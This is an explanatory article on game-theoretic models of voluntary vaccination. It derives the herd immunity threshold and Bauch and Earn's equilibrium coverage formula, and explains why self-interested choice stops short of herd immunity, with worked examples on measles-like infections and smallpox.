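# Free-riding in vaccination games and why rational self-interest stops short of herd immunity

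## Herd immunity and vaccination as a game

A vaccine against a contagious disease protects the person who receives it and, to a small extent, other people, because someone who cannot catch the infection cannot pass it on. When enough people are immune, the infection cannot keep spreading, and even those without immunity are safe from it. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity. As a population approaches it, the risk of staying unvaccinated falls, while the vaccine's side effects, price and inconvenience stay the same. This is a problem for any programme that leaves vaccination to individual choice. Since the 1980s, epidemiologists and economists have studied the problem formally, often with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They usually conclude that well-informed people who consider only their own interest will stop short of herd immunity.

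### The herd immunity threshold

How much immunity a population needs depends on how contagious the infection is. The standard measure of contagiousness is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. Hethcote (2000), in *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases*, gives estimates of about 5 for smallpox and polio, 7 for rubella and 16 for measles. An infection with an R0 below 1 dies out without intervention, because each case leads on average to less than one other.

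The simplest model that suits childhood diseases is the SIR model with births. Its three letters stand for susceptible people, who can catch the infection, infected people, who can pass it on, and recovered people, who are immune for life. Newborns enter the susceptible group at the rate μ, and people in all three groups die at the same rate, so the size of the population stays constant. Each person has β contacts per unit of time of the kind that would transmit the infection, spread at random over the population, and infected people recover at the rate γ. If s is the susceptible share of the population and i the infected share, then

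ds/dt = μ − βsi − μs

di/dt = βsi − (γ + μ)i

The term βsi is the rate of new infections. An infected person stays infectious for 1/(γ + μ) on average and makes β contacts per unit of time, so R0 = β/(γ + μ). When a share s of the population is susceptible, only that share of the contacts produces a new case, so each case leads to R0 × s others. The infected share therefore grows when R0 × s is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

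An epidemic uses up susceptible people until each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and without births the infection would then die out. Births slowly replenish the supply of susceptible people, so a smaller epidemic follows, and over decades the waves settle to a steady level at which each case causes exactly one new case on average. At that level R0 × s = 1, where s is the susceptible share of the population, so s = 1/R0. For measles, this is one person in sixteen. With an infectious period of about a week and a lifetime of 75 years, roughly one person in 4,000 has measles at any moment, and nearly everyone else has already had it.

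Now suppose that a share p of all newborns receives a perfect vaccine, meaning one that gives every recipient complete and lifelong protection. This share is the coverage. In a population free of the infection, the susceptible share is then 1 − p, and a case that arrives from outside leads to R0(1 − p) others. The infection cannot take hold if

R0(1 − p) < 1, that is, if p > 1 − 1/R0.

The herd immunity threshold, p_c, is 1 − 1/R0. If one case would infect R0 people in a fully susceptible population, all but one of them must be immune for the case to infect no more than one person. The threshold is 50 per cent for an R0 of 2, 80 per cent for an R0 of 5, and 93 per cent for an R0 of 15. The share of people who can go without the vaccine is 1/R0, so few people can refuse it when the infection is very contagious.

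Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, credit the threshold theorem to Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975, and point out that it assumes vaccination reaches people at random and people mix at random. Neither assumption holds in real populations. In a Dutch measles epidemic of 2,961 cases in 1999 and 2000, most of the unvaccinated patients belonged to a religious denomination that does not accept vaccination. Vaccines also fail in some recipients. Hethcote puts the efficacy of the measles vaccine at about 95 per cent, which raises the coverage needed from 94 to 99 per cent. Fine and colleagues therefore advise health authorities to aim to vaccinate everyone and hope to reach the real threshold, whatever it is.

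Cases begin to decline at the threshold, but if a population reaches it through infection instead of vaccination, the disease can keep spreading well past it. *The SIR model with demographics*, a University of Sheffield textbook chapter, gives the example of an infection with an R0 of 3. The epidemic peaks when two thirds of the population have caught it, which is exactly the threshold, but so many people are infectious by then that the share who have been infected passes 90 per cent before the epidemic ends.

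### Direct and indirect protection

A vaccine's direct protection is the immunity it gives the recipient. Two doses of the MMR vaccine completely protect over 99 per cent of recipients against measles, according to the Vaccine Knowledge Project's *How does herd immunity work?* Indirect protection is the lower risk that everyone else faces because recipients no longer transmit the infection. A vaccine that prevented illness but left people just as likely to catch and spread the infection would provide no indirect protection.

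The indirect effect, where it exists, can be large. Fine and colleagues report that after conjugate vaccines against pneumococcal and *Haemophilus* bacteria were introduced, one to two thirds of the total fall in disease in some populations occurred among people too old to have received them. The extreme case is a type of malaria vaccine, still under development when they wrote, that blocks the parasite inside the mosquito. It would not protect the recipient against infection or disease, so its only benefit would be reduced transmission.

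Indirect protection begins with the first vaccinations and grows as coverage rises. The chance that an unvaccinated person is ever infected, written π(p), falls steadily and reaches zero at the herd immunity threshold, p_c, which is 67 per cent coverage for an infection with an R0 of 3. But people protected only by the immunity of others remain fully susceptible, and outbreaks can occur when many of them gather in one place, as has happened with measles and mumps among university students.

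In economic terms, herd immunity is a public good because it is non-excludable and non-rivalrous (Giubilini, 2020, *Vaccination ethics*). Nobody can prevent unvaccinated people from benefiting from the immunity of those around them, and one person's protection does not reduce anyone else's, as with clean air. Because people benefit whether or not they contribute, they have an incentive to leave vaccination to others. In the vaccination literature, free-riding means declining the vaccine because other people's vaccination already lowers one's own risk. Giubilini treats this as a failure of fairness, but the game-theoretic models represent only the behaviour, without a moral judgement. A person who cannot have the vaccine for medical reasons receives the same indirect protection but is not a free-rider.

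Vaccination differs from a textbook public good because someone who gets vaccinated while the disease is common benefits greatly, whereas someone who pays for cleaner air gets only a tiny part of the benefit. The private benefit of vaccination shrinks as others get vaccinated, so each person's choice depends on what others choose.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Traffic is a simpler case of the same kind of dependence. A hundred drivers go home from the same town every evening by one of two roads. The bypass takes 40 minutes however many cars are on it. The main road is short but narrow and takes one minute for every car that uses it, so it takes 10 minutes if ten drivers choose it and 100 if they all do. In game theory, the drivers are the players and the roads are their strategies. A player's payoff is what he or she gets from the outcome, which here is the minutes spent driving,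 counted as a loss.

A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff, given what everyone else is doing. With ten cars on the main road, the best response of a driver on the bypass is to switch. With seventy there, the drivers on the main road do better to leave it. The switching stops when 40 cars are on the main road and 60 on the bypass. Both routes then take 40 minutes, and no driver can save time by changing road alone. A set of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own choice is a Nash equilibrium. (Thirty-nine cars on the main road would also qualify, since a fortieth driver would gain nothing by joining them. This ambiguity disappears in a continuum of players, a population so large that one person's choice has no effect on the totals.)

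At the equilibrium, the drivers spend a total of 4,000 minutes on the road. If only 20 took the main road and 80 took the bypass, the total would fall to 3,600 minutes. Those 20 would get home in half the time, and nobody would get home later than before. But this arrangement is unstable, because any of the 80 could switch to the main road and cut their journey from 40 minutes to 21. Switching slows down everyone already on the main road, but a self-interested driver ignores that delay.

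Vaccination resembles the bypass because its drawbacks do not depend on how many others choose it. Going without resembles the main road, which is attractive when few people take it and gets worse as more do. The players are the people who decide, often parents on behalf of their children. Equilibrium coverage, p*, is the share of people vaccinated when everyone's choices form a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium does not determine who makes which choice. Sixty drivers might take the bypass every evening, or all hundred might take it about six times in ten. Chang, Piraveenan and colleagues (2019), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of Infectious Disease Dynamics and Intervention Methods*, call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a choice made with set probabilities a mixed one. In a large population, both give the same coverage.

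Many papers, including *The Vaccination Game on Networks* (2025) and *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy* (Bauch, Galvani and Earn, 2003), compare the vaccination game to the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In both games, sensible individual choices can add up to a poor result for the group, but the incentives are not the same. Refusing a vaccine is not always the best choice, because a person surrounded by unvaccinated people and facing a dangerous disease does best to take a reasonably safe vaccine. Most models of voluntary vaccination therefore predict partial coverage, whereas a true prisoner's dilemma would lead to none.

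### How the idea arose

Daniel Bernoulli modelled smallpox mathematically in 1760, and the main line of epidemic models dates from the early twentieth century, but modellers added individual vaccination decisions only later. *The Economics of Vaccination* (Chen and Toxvaerd, 2014) dates the first economic analyses to 1973 and 1974. In those analyses, a central planner decides for the whole population and seeks the social optimum, the coverage that minimises the total cost of infection and vaccination over everyone.

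*Individual versus public priorities in the determination of optimal vaccination policies* (Fine and Clarkson, 1986) seems to be the earliest formal treatment of people deciding for themselves whether to vaccinate. Fine and Clarkson argued that public and private motives diverge because governments tend to decide on financial cost while individuals go by the risks they perceive, and because some vaccines also protect people who have not had them. They found that, under a broad range of conditions, rational and informed individuals would choose a lower uptake than the community would if it acted as a whole. They then applied this result to whooping cough in England over the previous thirty years to measure the public's changing view of the vaccine's risks. Because that application assumes English parents chose rationally, it cannot be used as evidence that they did.

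Economists approached the question through the theory of market failure. Stiglitz argued in 1988, without a formal model, that governments should intervene because private demand for vaccines would be too low. Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator (1991), in *Externalities and compulsary vaccinations*, showed that free choice, though not optimal, is better than requiring everyone to be vaccinated. Geoffard and Philipson (1995), in *Disease Eradication*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 1997, added the course of the disease over time, with vaccination at birth. Francis published a contrary result in 1997. In his model, identical people can take a perfect vaccine at any moment, nobody recovers from the infection without it, and the market reaches the social optimum without intervention. Chen and Toxvaerd regard this as the natural benchmark for the field, and show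 that the result can fail if any one of his assumptions is dropped.

Epidemiological modellers took up the subject in 2003, when Bauch and colleagues combined game theory with an epidemic model of a smallpox attack. In *Vaccination and the theory of games*, Bauch and Earn (2004) did the same for childhood diseases that circulate all the time. Others have since extended the approach to diseases including influenza, polio, Ebola and COVID-19. In a review of this literature, Chang and colleagues observed that models have drifted from random mixing towards social networks, and from people who calculate for themselves towards people who imitate one another.

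### Below the threshold and below the optimum

Authors in this field make two claims that they do not always separate. One is that equilibrium coverage lies below the herd immunity threshold, p* < p_c, which is a prediction that the infection will keep circulating. Bauch and Earn mean this when they write that self-interest might preclude the complete eradication of a disease. The other claim, already in Fine and Clarkson, is that equilibrium coverage lies below the social optimum. This is a judgement about welfare, and it depends on how one counts the costs of illness and vaccination.

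The best coverage for a population can be below the herd immunity threshold. If a vaccine were more harmful than the disease it prevents, self-interested people would refuse it, and a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would not want them to take it. Coverage would be zero, which is far below the threshold but also optimal. The smallpox model of Bauch and colleagues gives a less extreme example. In that model, where an attack may never come and people can still be vaccinated after one, the best coverage before an attack is 47 per cent, although an R0 of 5 puts the threshold at 80 per cent.

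With a perfect vaccine and the steady conditions of the SIR model with births, optimal coverage cannot be above the herd immunity threshold, because once coverage has passed the threshold and the infection has gone, further vaccinations have drawbacks but prevent no infections. Coverage below the optimum is therefore always below the threshold. However, a population without herd immunity may already have reached the optimum, since the optimum can itself be below the threshold.

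## Why coverage stops below the threshold: the classical model

Suppose that coverage is at or above the herd immunity threshold, p_c. The infection can no longer spread, so unvaccinated people run no risk of catching it. Vaccination still involves some inconvenience or discomfort, if only a lost afternoon and a sore arm, so a self-interested parent with a newborn child does better to decline it. No coverage level from p_c to 100 per cent can therefore be a Nash equilibrium, and voluntary coverage settles below the threshold.

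This argument holds however severe the disease is. A disease might kill a third of the people who catch it, but at the threshold nobody catches it, so a parent is comparing a small risk from the vaccine with no risk from infection. Bauch and Earn therefore write that even the slightest vaccine risk at that point outweighs the risk from infection. *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* describes voluntary programmes as potential victims of their own success, since vaccination removes the danger that gave people a reason to vaccinate.

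*Optimal vaccination choice, vaccination games, and rational exemption* (2009) calls the conclusion the "elimination impossible" result and proves it for families that know about herd immunity. The paper suggests that limited information might explain why universal vaccination occurs at all. On that view, some populations reach very high coverage because parents do not make the calculation the argument assumes.

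### What the argument takes for granted

Bauch and Earn combined this argument with the SIR model with births, and the result is the classical model of voluntary vaccination. It has eight premises:

- Parents care only about the risk to their own child.
- The vaccine costs every recipient something, so the relative vaccination cost, r, is above zero. (This is the cost or risk of the vaccine divided by the cost or risk of being infected.)
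- Parents know the current coverage, the true risks of the vaccine and the disease, and how the chance of infection depends on coverage.
- The population is a continuum of players, so one child more or less leaves coverage unchanged.
- The vaccine is perfect.
- People mix at random, so every unvaccinated child faces the same risk.
- Parents choose once, at birth, and nobody can have the vaccine later.
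- Parents go by the long-run risk, which is the chance that an unvaccinated child ever catches the infection once it has settled at its steady level for the current coverage.

Researchers still start from much the same assumptions. Lopez, Majid and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical model of voluntary vaccination against schistosomiasis*, studied a future vaccine against schistosomiasis, a disease people catch from parasitic worms in fresh water. They assumed that players are rational and self-interested and have complete information, that the epidemic is at its steady level, and that one person's decision does not change the level of infection. They did not assume a perfect vaccine, because they expected protection to wear off after about six and a half years.

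The argument depends mainly on people being self-interested, seeing some drawback to vaccination and being correctly informed. A parent who wants to protect a neighbour's baby has a reason to vaccinate at the threshold, and so does a parent who wrongly believes that measles is still common. People who see no drawback to vaccination may take the vaccine at any coverage, so herd immunity is out of reach only if they make up less than p_c of the population. That limit is half the population for an infection with an R0 of 2 and fourteen in fifteen people for an R0 of 15.

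The model assumes a continuum of parents so that one parent's refusal at the threshold doesn't push coverage below it. In a village of thirty families, a single refusal might do so, and the parent would have to take that into account.

The model assumes a perfect vaccine and random mixing, so the whole population has a single threshold at which everyone's risk of infection is zero. It also assumes that each person's vaccination is decided once, at birth, which suits vaccines that protect for life. Chang and colleagues found that modellers use a one-off game for such vaccines, or where people can be vaccinated only in a short window, as before an influenza season. Because the model uses the long-run risk of infection, the current state of an epidemic doesn't affect the decision. But an infection can keep spreading well after the population has crossed the threshold, so someone deciding during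 an outbreak may still have good reason to want the vaccine.

The steady-state calculation also leaves out infections that arrive from abroad. Even when coverage is above the threshold, an imported case can infect a few people before transmission dies out. With regular imports, an unvaccinated child faces a small risk at any coverage below 100 per cent, and a parent who thinks the vaccine's drawbacks are smaller than that risk would still vaccinate. The strict result applies to a closed population, or to a disease that is disappearing everywhere at once.

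### The risk of going without the vaccine

The general argument places the equilibrium somewhere below p_c. To find out how far below, one needs a formula for the infection risk π(p), which Bauch and Earn took from the SIR model with births. When a share p of newborns receives the vaccine, only the remaining 1 − p enter the susceptible group, and the equation for the susceptible share s becomes

ds/dt = μ(1 − p) − βsi − μs.

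The equation for the infected share i does not change, so the steady level of s is still 1/R0, whatever the coverage. As long as the infection persists, vaccinating half of all newborns reduces the number of infections but not the number of susceptible people, because unvaccinated people stay susceptible for longer when infections are rarer.

A susceptible person catches the infection at the rate βi. Setting ds/dt to zero and putting 1/R0 in place of s gives

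βi = μ(R0(1 − p) − 1).

The same person dies of other causes at the rate μ. The chance that infection comes before death is the infection rate divided by the sum of the two rates, βi/(βi + μ), which simplifies to

π(p) = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)).

This holds as long as coverage is below p_c. From p_c upwards the infection is absent and π(p) is zero.

For an infection with an R0 of 15, the herd immunity threshold is 93.33 per cent. If nobody is vaccinated, a child's risk of ever being infected is 1 − 1/15, or 93.3 per cent, and the remaining one in fifteen die of something else first. At 50 per cent coverage, an unvaccinated child's risk is still 86.7 per cent. It falls to 66.7 per cent at 80 per cent coverage, 33.3 per cent at 90 per cent and 4.8 per cent at 93 per cent, and reaches zero at the threshold. Other people's vaccination therefore does little to reduce this risk at low coverage, and most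 of the fall comes after coverage passes 80 per cent.

As coverage rises, the average age at infection increases well before the lifetime risk falls much. With a lifetime of 75 years, an unvaccinated person in this example waits on average about 5 years for the infection at zero coverage, and between 11 and 12 years at 50 per cent. Both waits are short compared with a lifetime, so the lifetime risk stays high. At 90 per cent coverage the average wait would be 150 years, and most unvaccinated people would die without catching the infection. In the classical model, an infection at 35 is as bad as one at 5. For a disease that is more dangerous in adults, the model therefore understates the risk of going unvaccinated at high coverage.

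### Equilibrium coverage

Let being infected count as a loss of 1. A vaccinated child then loses r for certain, and an unvaccinated child loses π(p) on average. Parents vaccinate if π(p) is greater than r and decline if it is smaller. If some parents vaccinate, others decline and none of them has a reason to change, the two losses must be equal:

1 − 1/(R0(1 − p*)) = r.

Solving for p* gives Bauch and Earn's formula for equilibrium coverage,

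p* = 1 − 1/((1 − r)R0).

The formula applies when (1 − r)R0 is above 1, or equivalently when r is below 1 − 1/R0. The quantity 1 − 1/R0 is both the herd immunity threshold and π(0), the risk of infection in a population with no vaccination, which is the highest risk an unvaccinated person can face. If r is above this value, a self-interested parent refuses the vaccine even when everyone else has refused it too, and p* is zero.

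Subtracting p* from p_c shows how far coverage falls short of the threshold:

p_c − p* = r/((1 − r)R0).

The gap is positive for every r above zero, which confirms the general argument. It is also the share of newborns who ever catch the infection. That share is the unvaccinated proportion multiplied by their risk of infection, (1 − p)π(p), which equals p_c − p. If coverage is one percentage point below the threshold, one per cent of each generation catches the infection.

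For an R0 of 15 the results are as follows.

| Relative vaccination cost, r | Equilibrium coverage, p* | Gap below the threshold, in percentage points | People ever infected, per million births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.327% | 0.007 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 92.6% | 0.7 | 7,400 |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 6.7 | 67,000 |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 60 | 600,000 |
| above 0.933 | 0% | 93.3 | 933,000 |

When the vaccine is a thousand times less harmful than the infection, the shortfall is seven thousandths of a percentage point, which is too small for any health authority to measure. A country with 700,000 births a year would have about 47 infections a year at this equilibrium, compared with more than 650,000 without a vaccine. If each case is infectious for a week, there would on average be fewer than one infectious person in the country at any moment. Transmission continues forever in the SIR model because the model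 allows fractions of a person. In a real country of that size, chance would soon end transmission, and the infection would return only from abroad. For a small r, then, the impossibility result is strictly true of the model but tells us very little about how much disease people will suffer.

As r rises, the gap grows slowly at first and then very fast. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers coverage by 6 percentage points, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers coverage by another 53. Because the infection risk π(p) stays high until coverage is close to the threshold, a vaccine with a moderate r remains worth having until nearly everyone else has had it. Most people refuse the vaccine only if they believe it is almost as bad as the disease, which some do believe during a vaccine scare.

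For the same r, the gap between voluntary coverage and the herd immunity threshold is smaller when the infection is more contagious. At an r of 0.5, voluntary coverage against an infection with an R0 of 5 is 60 per cent, which is 20 points below the threshold. For an R0 of 15 the gap is 6.7 points, even though the threshold is higher. At any given coverage, an unvaccinated person is more likely to catch a more contagious infection, so more people choose vaccination out of self-interest.

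The impossibility result does not hold when r is exactly zero, that is, when the vaccine is free, harmless and no trouble to get. Every parent then wants it as long as coverage is below p_c. From p_c upwards, vaccination has no drawback or benefit, so parents are indifferent. Every coverage level from p_c to 100 per cent is therefore an equilibrium. Herd immunity is then compatible with self-interest, although self-interest does not push coverage past the threshold.

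The value of r depends on which harms are counted. In their smallpox model, Bauch and colleagues counted only deaths, and put the risk of dying at one in a million from the vaccine and 30 per cent from smallpox. That makes r about 0.000003. If smallpox were always circulating, with their assumed R0 of 5, the formula would put voluntary coverage less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point below the 80 per cent threshold. In their own model, with the same vaccine and disease, voluntary coverage at equilibrium was only 19 per cent, because a bioterrorist attack has a probability of just 1 per cent and people can still get the vaccine after it. The tiny gaps in the table therefore depend on a safe vaccine, a disease that is always present and a single chance to be vaccinated.

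It also matters whether the goal is to end transmission or to make the disease rare. For schistosomiasis, the official target is to bring the prevalence of heavy infections below 1 per cent. Lopez and colleagues found that self-interested people would vaccinate often enough to meet a 1 per cent limit only if the cost of the vaccine were low enough relative to the cost of the disease. This relative cost mattered more than any other factor in their calculations.

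### A single equilibrium, and the way back to it

The formula gives one value of p* for each r because infection risk falls steadily as coverage rises, from its highest value at zero coverage to zero at p_c. On a graph of risk against coverage, the cost of the vaccine is a horizontal line. The falling curve crosses this line at most once, and p* is the coverage where they cross. If the line lies above the whole curve, the only equilibrium is for nobody to vaccinate.

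Coverage also returns to p* after a disturbance. With an R0 of 15 and an r of 0.1, p* is 92.6 per cent, and parents vaccinate only if an unvaccinated child's chance of infection is above 10 per cent. If coverage slips to 90 per cent, that chance is 33 per cent, so the next parents vaccinate and coverage rises. If coverage reaches 93 per cent, the chance is only 4.8 per cent, so the next parents decline and coverage falls. This reasoning gives the direction of the change but not its course over time. A change in coverage takes years to have its full effect on the infection, and the classical model assumes that parents base their decision on the long-run risk.

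Bauch and colleagues proved a stronger property for their smallpox game, and the proof carries over to childhood diseases. If everyone vaccinates with probability p* and a group of any size, short of the whole population, switches to a different probability, the group fares worse on average than the people who kept to p*. When the group vaccinates less often, total coverage drops and the risk of going without the vaccine rises above the risk of taking it. Vaccinating becomes the better choice, and the people who kept to p* make that choice more often than the group does. When the group vaccinates more often, total coverage rises and declining becomes the better choice, which the people who kept to p* again make more often.

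The proof depends on the infection risk falling steadily as coverage rises. *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in vaccination games* (Bai, 2016) identifies this as a crucial condition for a unique equilibrium and shows that it holds in several standard epidemic models, including some with an imperfect vaccine. When the population mixes at random, each of these games has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

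More general models can have several equilibria. *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination* (2024) proves that at least one always exists, and that stable and unstable ones alternate when there are several. The risk curve could, for example, fall below the cost line, climb back above it and fall again. Coverage returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance where the curve crosses the line on its way down, but moves further away where it crosses on its way up, because a few more vaccinations there make the vaccine more attractive to everyone else. The coverage a population ends up with would then depend on where it started. Having several equilibria would not help a population reach herd immunity, however, because every equilibrium is below p_c as long as the infection risk is zero from p_c upwards and the vaccine costs something.

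### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

Declining a vaccine, unlike refusing to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, is not a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever others do. With an R0 of 15 and an r of 0.1, a child in a wholly unvaccinated population has a 93 per cent chance of catching the disease, and the vaccine's expected harm is a tenth of that from infection. Perfectly selfish parents therefore vaccinate until coverage reaches 92.6 per cent, less than a percentage point below the herd immunity threshold.

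*Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, an experimental study, includes a version small enough to write down in full. One of three people is already infected, and herd immunity requires only one of the other two to vaccinate. Suppose that the vaccine costs 0.2, that infection costs 1, and that both are sure to be infected if neither vaccinates. The losses of either one are then:

| | The other vaccinates | The other declines |
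|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Decline | 0 | 1 |

The best choice is to decline if the other person is certain to vaccinate, and to vaccinate if the other person is certain to decline. Game theorists know this pattern as the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but would sooner swerve than crash. *Mixed Equilibrium Vaccination Patterns in a Contagion Network* (2018) makes the same comparison. There is an equilibrium in which one person vaccinates and the other free-rides, though nothing in the game determines which of them does which. There is another in which both choose at random and vaccinate with a probability of 80 per cent. Both then vaccinate 64 per cent of the time, which is one vaccination more than they need, and neither does 4 per cent of the time. (When exactly one vaccinates, the pair has herd immunity in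 equilibrium despite the cost. This can happen because that person's own choice decides whether the infection spreads, which is never so in a continuum.)

Changing the cost of the vaccine cannot turn this table into a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate do better than if both refuse, but a player who cooperates alone does worse. A perfect vaccine gives its recipient the same result whether or not the other person has it. If vaccinating alone is worse than the outcome when both decline, vaccinating together is worse too, so both people are better off declining.

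In a large population, declining becomes the dominant strategy when r is above p_c, and in a narrow part of that range the game is close to a prisoner's dilemma. If R0 is 15 and r is 0.95, everyone declines and loses 0.933 on average. If each newborn instead had a 93.3 per cent chance of being vaccinated, the infection would disappear and the average loss would fall to 0.95 × 0.933, or 0.887. Before knowing who would be vaccinated, everyone would be better off under this arrangement, yet nobody would choose the vaccine. A vaccine 95 per cent as bad as the disease would be very unlikely to reach the market, but frightened parents might believe that a vaccine they are offered is that harmful.

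Outside that range, the classical vaccination game also differs from a prisoner's dilemma in what people gain from cooperating. At the voluntary equilibrium, a vaccinated person loses r and an unvaccinated person loses π(p*), which equals r. Free-riders therefore do no better on average than the people whose vaccination they rely on, just as every driver in the traffic example takes 40 minutes on either road. Bauch and colleagues point out that this is why the expected death rate in their model equals the vaccine's death risk over a wide range of conditions. If everyone were vaccinated, everyone would still lose r, so universal vaccination leaves people exactly as well off as free choice does, whereas universal cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma would improve on the equilibrium.

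Coverage of exactly p_c would be an improvement, because the infection would be gone and one person in R0 would need no vaccine. But only the unvaccinated would gain. The vaccinated would still lose r, and the few extra people needed to raise coverage to p_c would gain nothing by getting vaccinated.

Bauch and colleagues compared the vaccination game with the prisoner's dilemma because cooperation is not stable in either, which is true if cooperation means universal vaccination. *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* notes that authors have used "free-rider problem", "prisoner's dilemma" and "tragedy of the commons" for the same effect. This looser use has spread to the press. In December 2020, as COVID-19 vaccination was beginning, the blog post *No, It’s Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma (the second in a continuing series)* disputed a news article's description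 of the pandemic as a prisoner's dilemma, and observed that much of the public discussion was about who would get the vaccine first. People do not compete for the chance to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may well compete to be vaccinated when coverage is near zero, because the vaccine is then worth most to the person who receives it. However, high demand in the first month is not evidence of what people will do once nine in ten have been vaccinated.

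Ntais and Talias (2026), in *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, conclude that no single game fits every vaccination decision. They find that the decision can resemble a snowdrift game, a threshold public-good game or a coordination game, depending on how contagious the disease is, how well the vaccine works, how people see the risks and what social norms prevail. In the snowdrift game, also called chicken, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each hopes the other will shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay there. In a threshold public-good game, the benefit arrives only once enough people have contributed. This is nearly true of a very contagious infection, because the risk to the unvaccinated doesn't fall much until coverage is high. In a coordination game, each player wants to do what most others do, for instance because parents disapprove of those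 who break with local custom. Each vaccination therefore makes the next more likely, whereas in the classical model it makes the next less likely. If the social pressure is strong enough to outweigh the drawbacks of vaccination, full coverage can be an equilibrium even though the infection has gone.

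## How large the shortfall is, and what subsidies and mandates change

The gap between equilibrium coverage and the herd immunity threshold does not by itself show how much people lose because of it. For that, one has to compare the average loss at equilibrium with the lowest average loss the population could achieve. In the classical model, with the loss from infection set at 1, the average loss per newborn at coverage p is

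C(p) = rp + (1 − p)π(p).

Here rp is the cost of the vaccinations, and (1 − p)π(p) is the share of newborns who ever catch the infection. Below the threshold that share equals p_c − p, so

C(p) = p_c − (1 − r)p.

One more vaccination therefore adds r to the total loss and prevents exactly one infection, either in the recipient or in someone else. *Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases* (Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues, 2022) finds the same constant benefit in a similar model, and notes that this result depends on the simple way the model represents new infections. For every r below 1, the average loss keeps falling until coverage reaches p_c, where there are no infections left to prevent, so p_c is the social optimum. *Simple economics of vaccination* (Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas, 2024) also proves this.

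At the optimum, a share p_c of newborns lose r each and nobody catches the infection, so the average loss is r × p_c. At the voluntary equilibrium the average loss is r, for vaccinated and unvaccinated people alike. Dividing one by the other gives the excess:

r/(r × p_c) − 1 = 1/p_c − 1 = 1/(R0 − 1).

By this calculation, the combined burden of vaccination and disease is higher under free choice than at the optimum by 7 per cent if R0 is 15, 25 per cent if R0 is 5 and 100 per cent if R0 is 2. At the optimum, a fraction 1/R0 of the population avoids both the vaccine and the disease, and this benefit is lost at the free-choice equilibrium. The loss is small for very contagious infections because few people could go unvaccinated even at the optimum.

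When r is below p_c, the percentage excess does not depend on r. The absolute loss is r/R0, so it is tiny when the vaccine is much less harmful than the disease. When r is between p_c and 1, nobody chooses the vaccine, and the percentage excess is 1/r − 1, which falls to zero as r approaches 1.

If the disease became twice as harmful, more people would vaccinate, but the average loss at equilibrium would still be the cost of the vaccine. Most of that loss comes from vaccination rather than illness (93 per cent when R0 is 15 and r is 0.1). *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999) therefore argues that official estimates of a disease's burden, which count only the harm to people who fall ill, miss almost all the loss from diseases that vaccines prevent.

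### Smallpox: an optimum below the threshold

In the classical model, the optimum and the herd immunity threshold are the same coverage for any r below 1. The smallpox model of Bauch and colleagues separates them. People in that model choose between vaccination now and waiting. Those who wait will seek the vaccine if terrorists release the virus, but they may catch smallpox before they get it. Let a be the probability of an attack, d_v the risk of dying from the vaccine, d_s the risk of dying from smallpox, and φ(p) the chance that someone who waited catches smallpox after an attack. The two choices then carry these risks of death:

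vaccinate now: d_v

wait: a[φ(p)d_s + (1 − φ(p))d_v]

In this scenario, an attack exposes 5,000 people, and after 14 days the authorities begin to vaccinate a tenth of the population per day until no susceptible people are left. With an attack probability of 1 per cent and the death risks given earlier, the two choices are equally dangerous when φ(p) is about 1 in 3,000. Coverage of 19 per cent lowers φ(p) to that level, so voluntary vaccination stops there.

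Free choice leads to 54 per cent more deaths than the optimal coverage of 47 per cent. In a population of 300 million, the model implies about 300 expected deaths under free choice, including 57 from pre-attack vaccination. At the optimum it implies about 195, including 141 from pre-attack vaccination. A planner would therefore accept 84 more deaths from pre-attack vaccination to prevent about 190 others.

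But the planner would not aim for herd immunity. Reaching the model's threshold by vaccinating 80 per cent of people in advance would kill 240 people, more than the total deaths at the optimum. Voluntary coverage is 61 percentage points below the threshold but only 28 points below the optimum.

Several of these inputs were guesses, so Bauch and colleagues repeated the calculation 100,000 times with random values from plausible ranges, including an attack probability between 0.1 and 5 per cent and an R0 between 3.5 and 6. Equilibrium coverage never exceeded the optimum in these runs, but the size of the shortfall depended heavily on the threat. Coverage averaged 48 per cent against an optimum of 65 per cent, and deaths were 22 per cent higher on average. Polls at the time suggested that about 60 per cent of Americans would choose vaccination before an attack. The model gives that figure if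 the attack probability is 4.7 per cent. People may have thought an attack more likely than the modellers did, or something other than self-interest may have motivated them.

### When costs differ between people

So far everyone has had the same r. In reality r varies, because some people fear needles, some live far from a clinic and some would suffer more from the disease. People with an r below π(p) vaccinate, so equilibrium coverage is the p at which a share p of the population has an r below π(p).

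Voluntary vaccination can reach herd immunity only if at least a fraction p_c of the population sees no drawback to the vaccine. For these people r is zero, or negative if, for instance, the vaccine gives them peace of mind or their job requires it. Variation in r is not enough by itself, because even in a large group with a very small positive r, people stop getting vaccinated before coverage reaches p_c.

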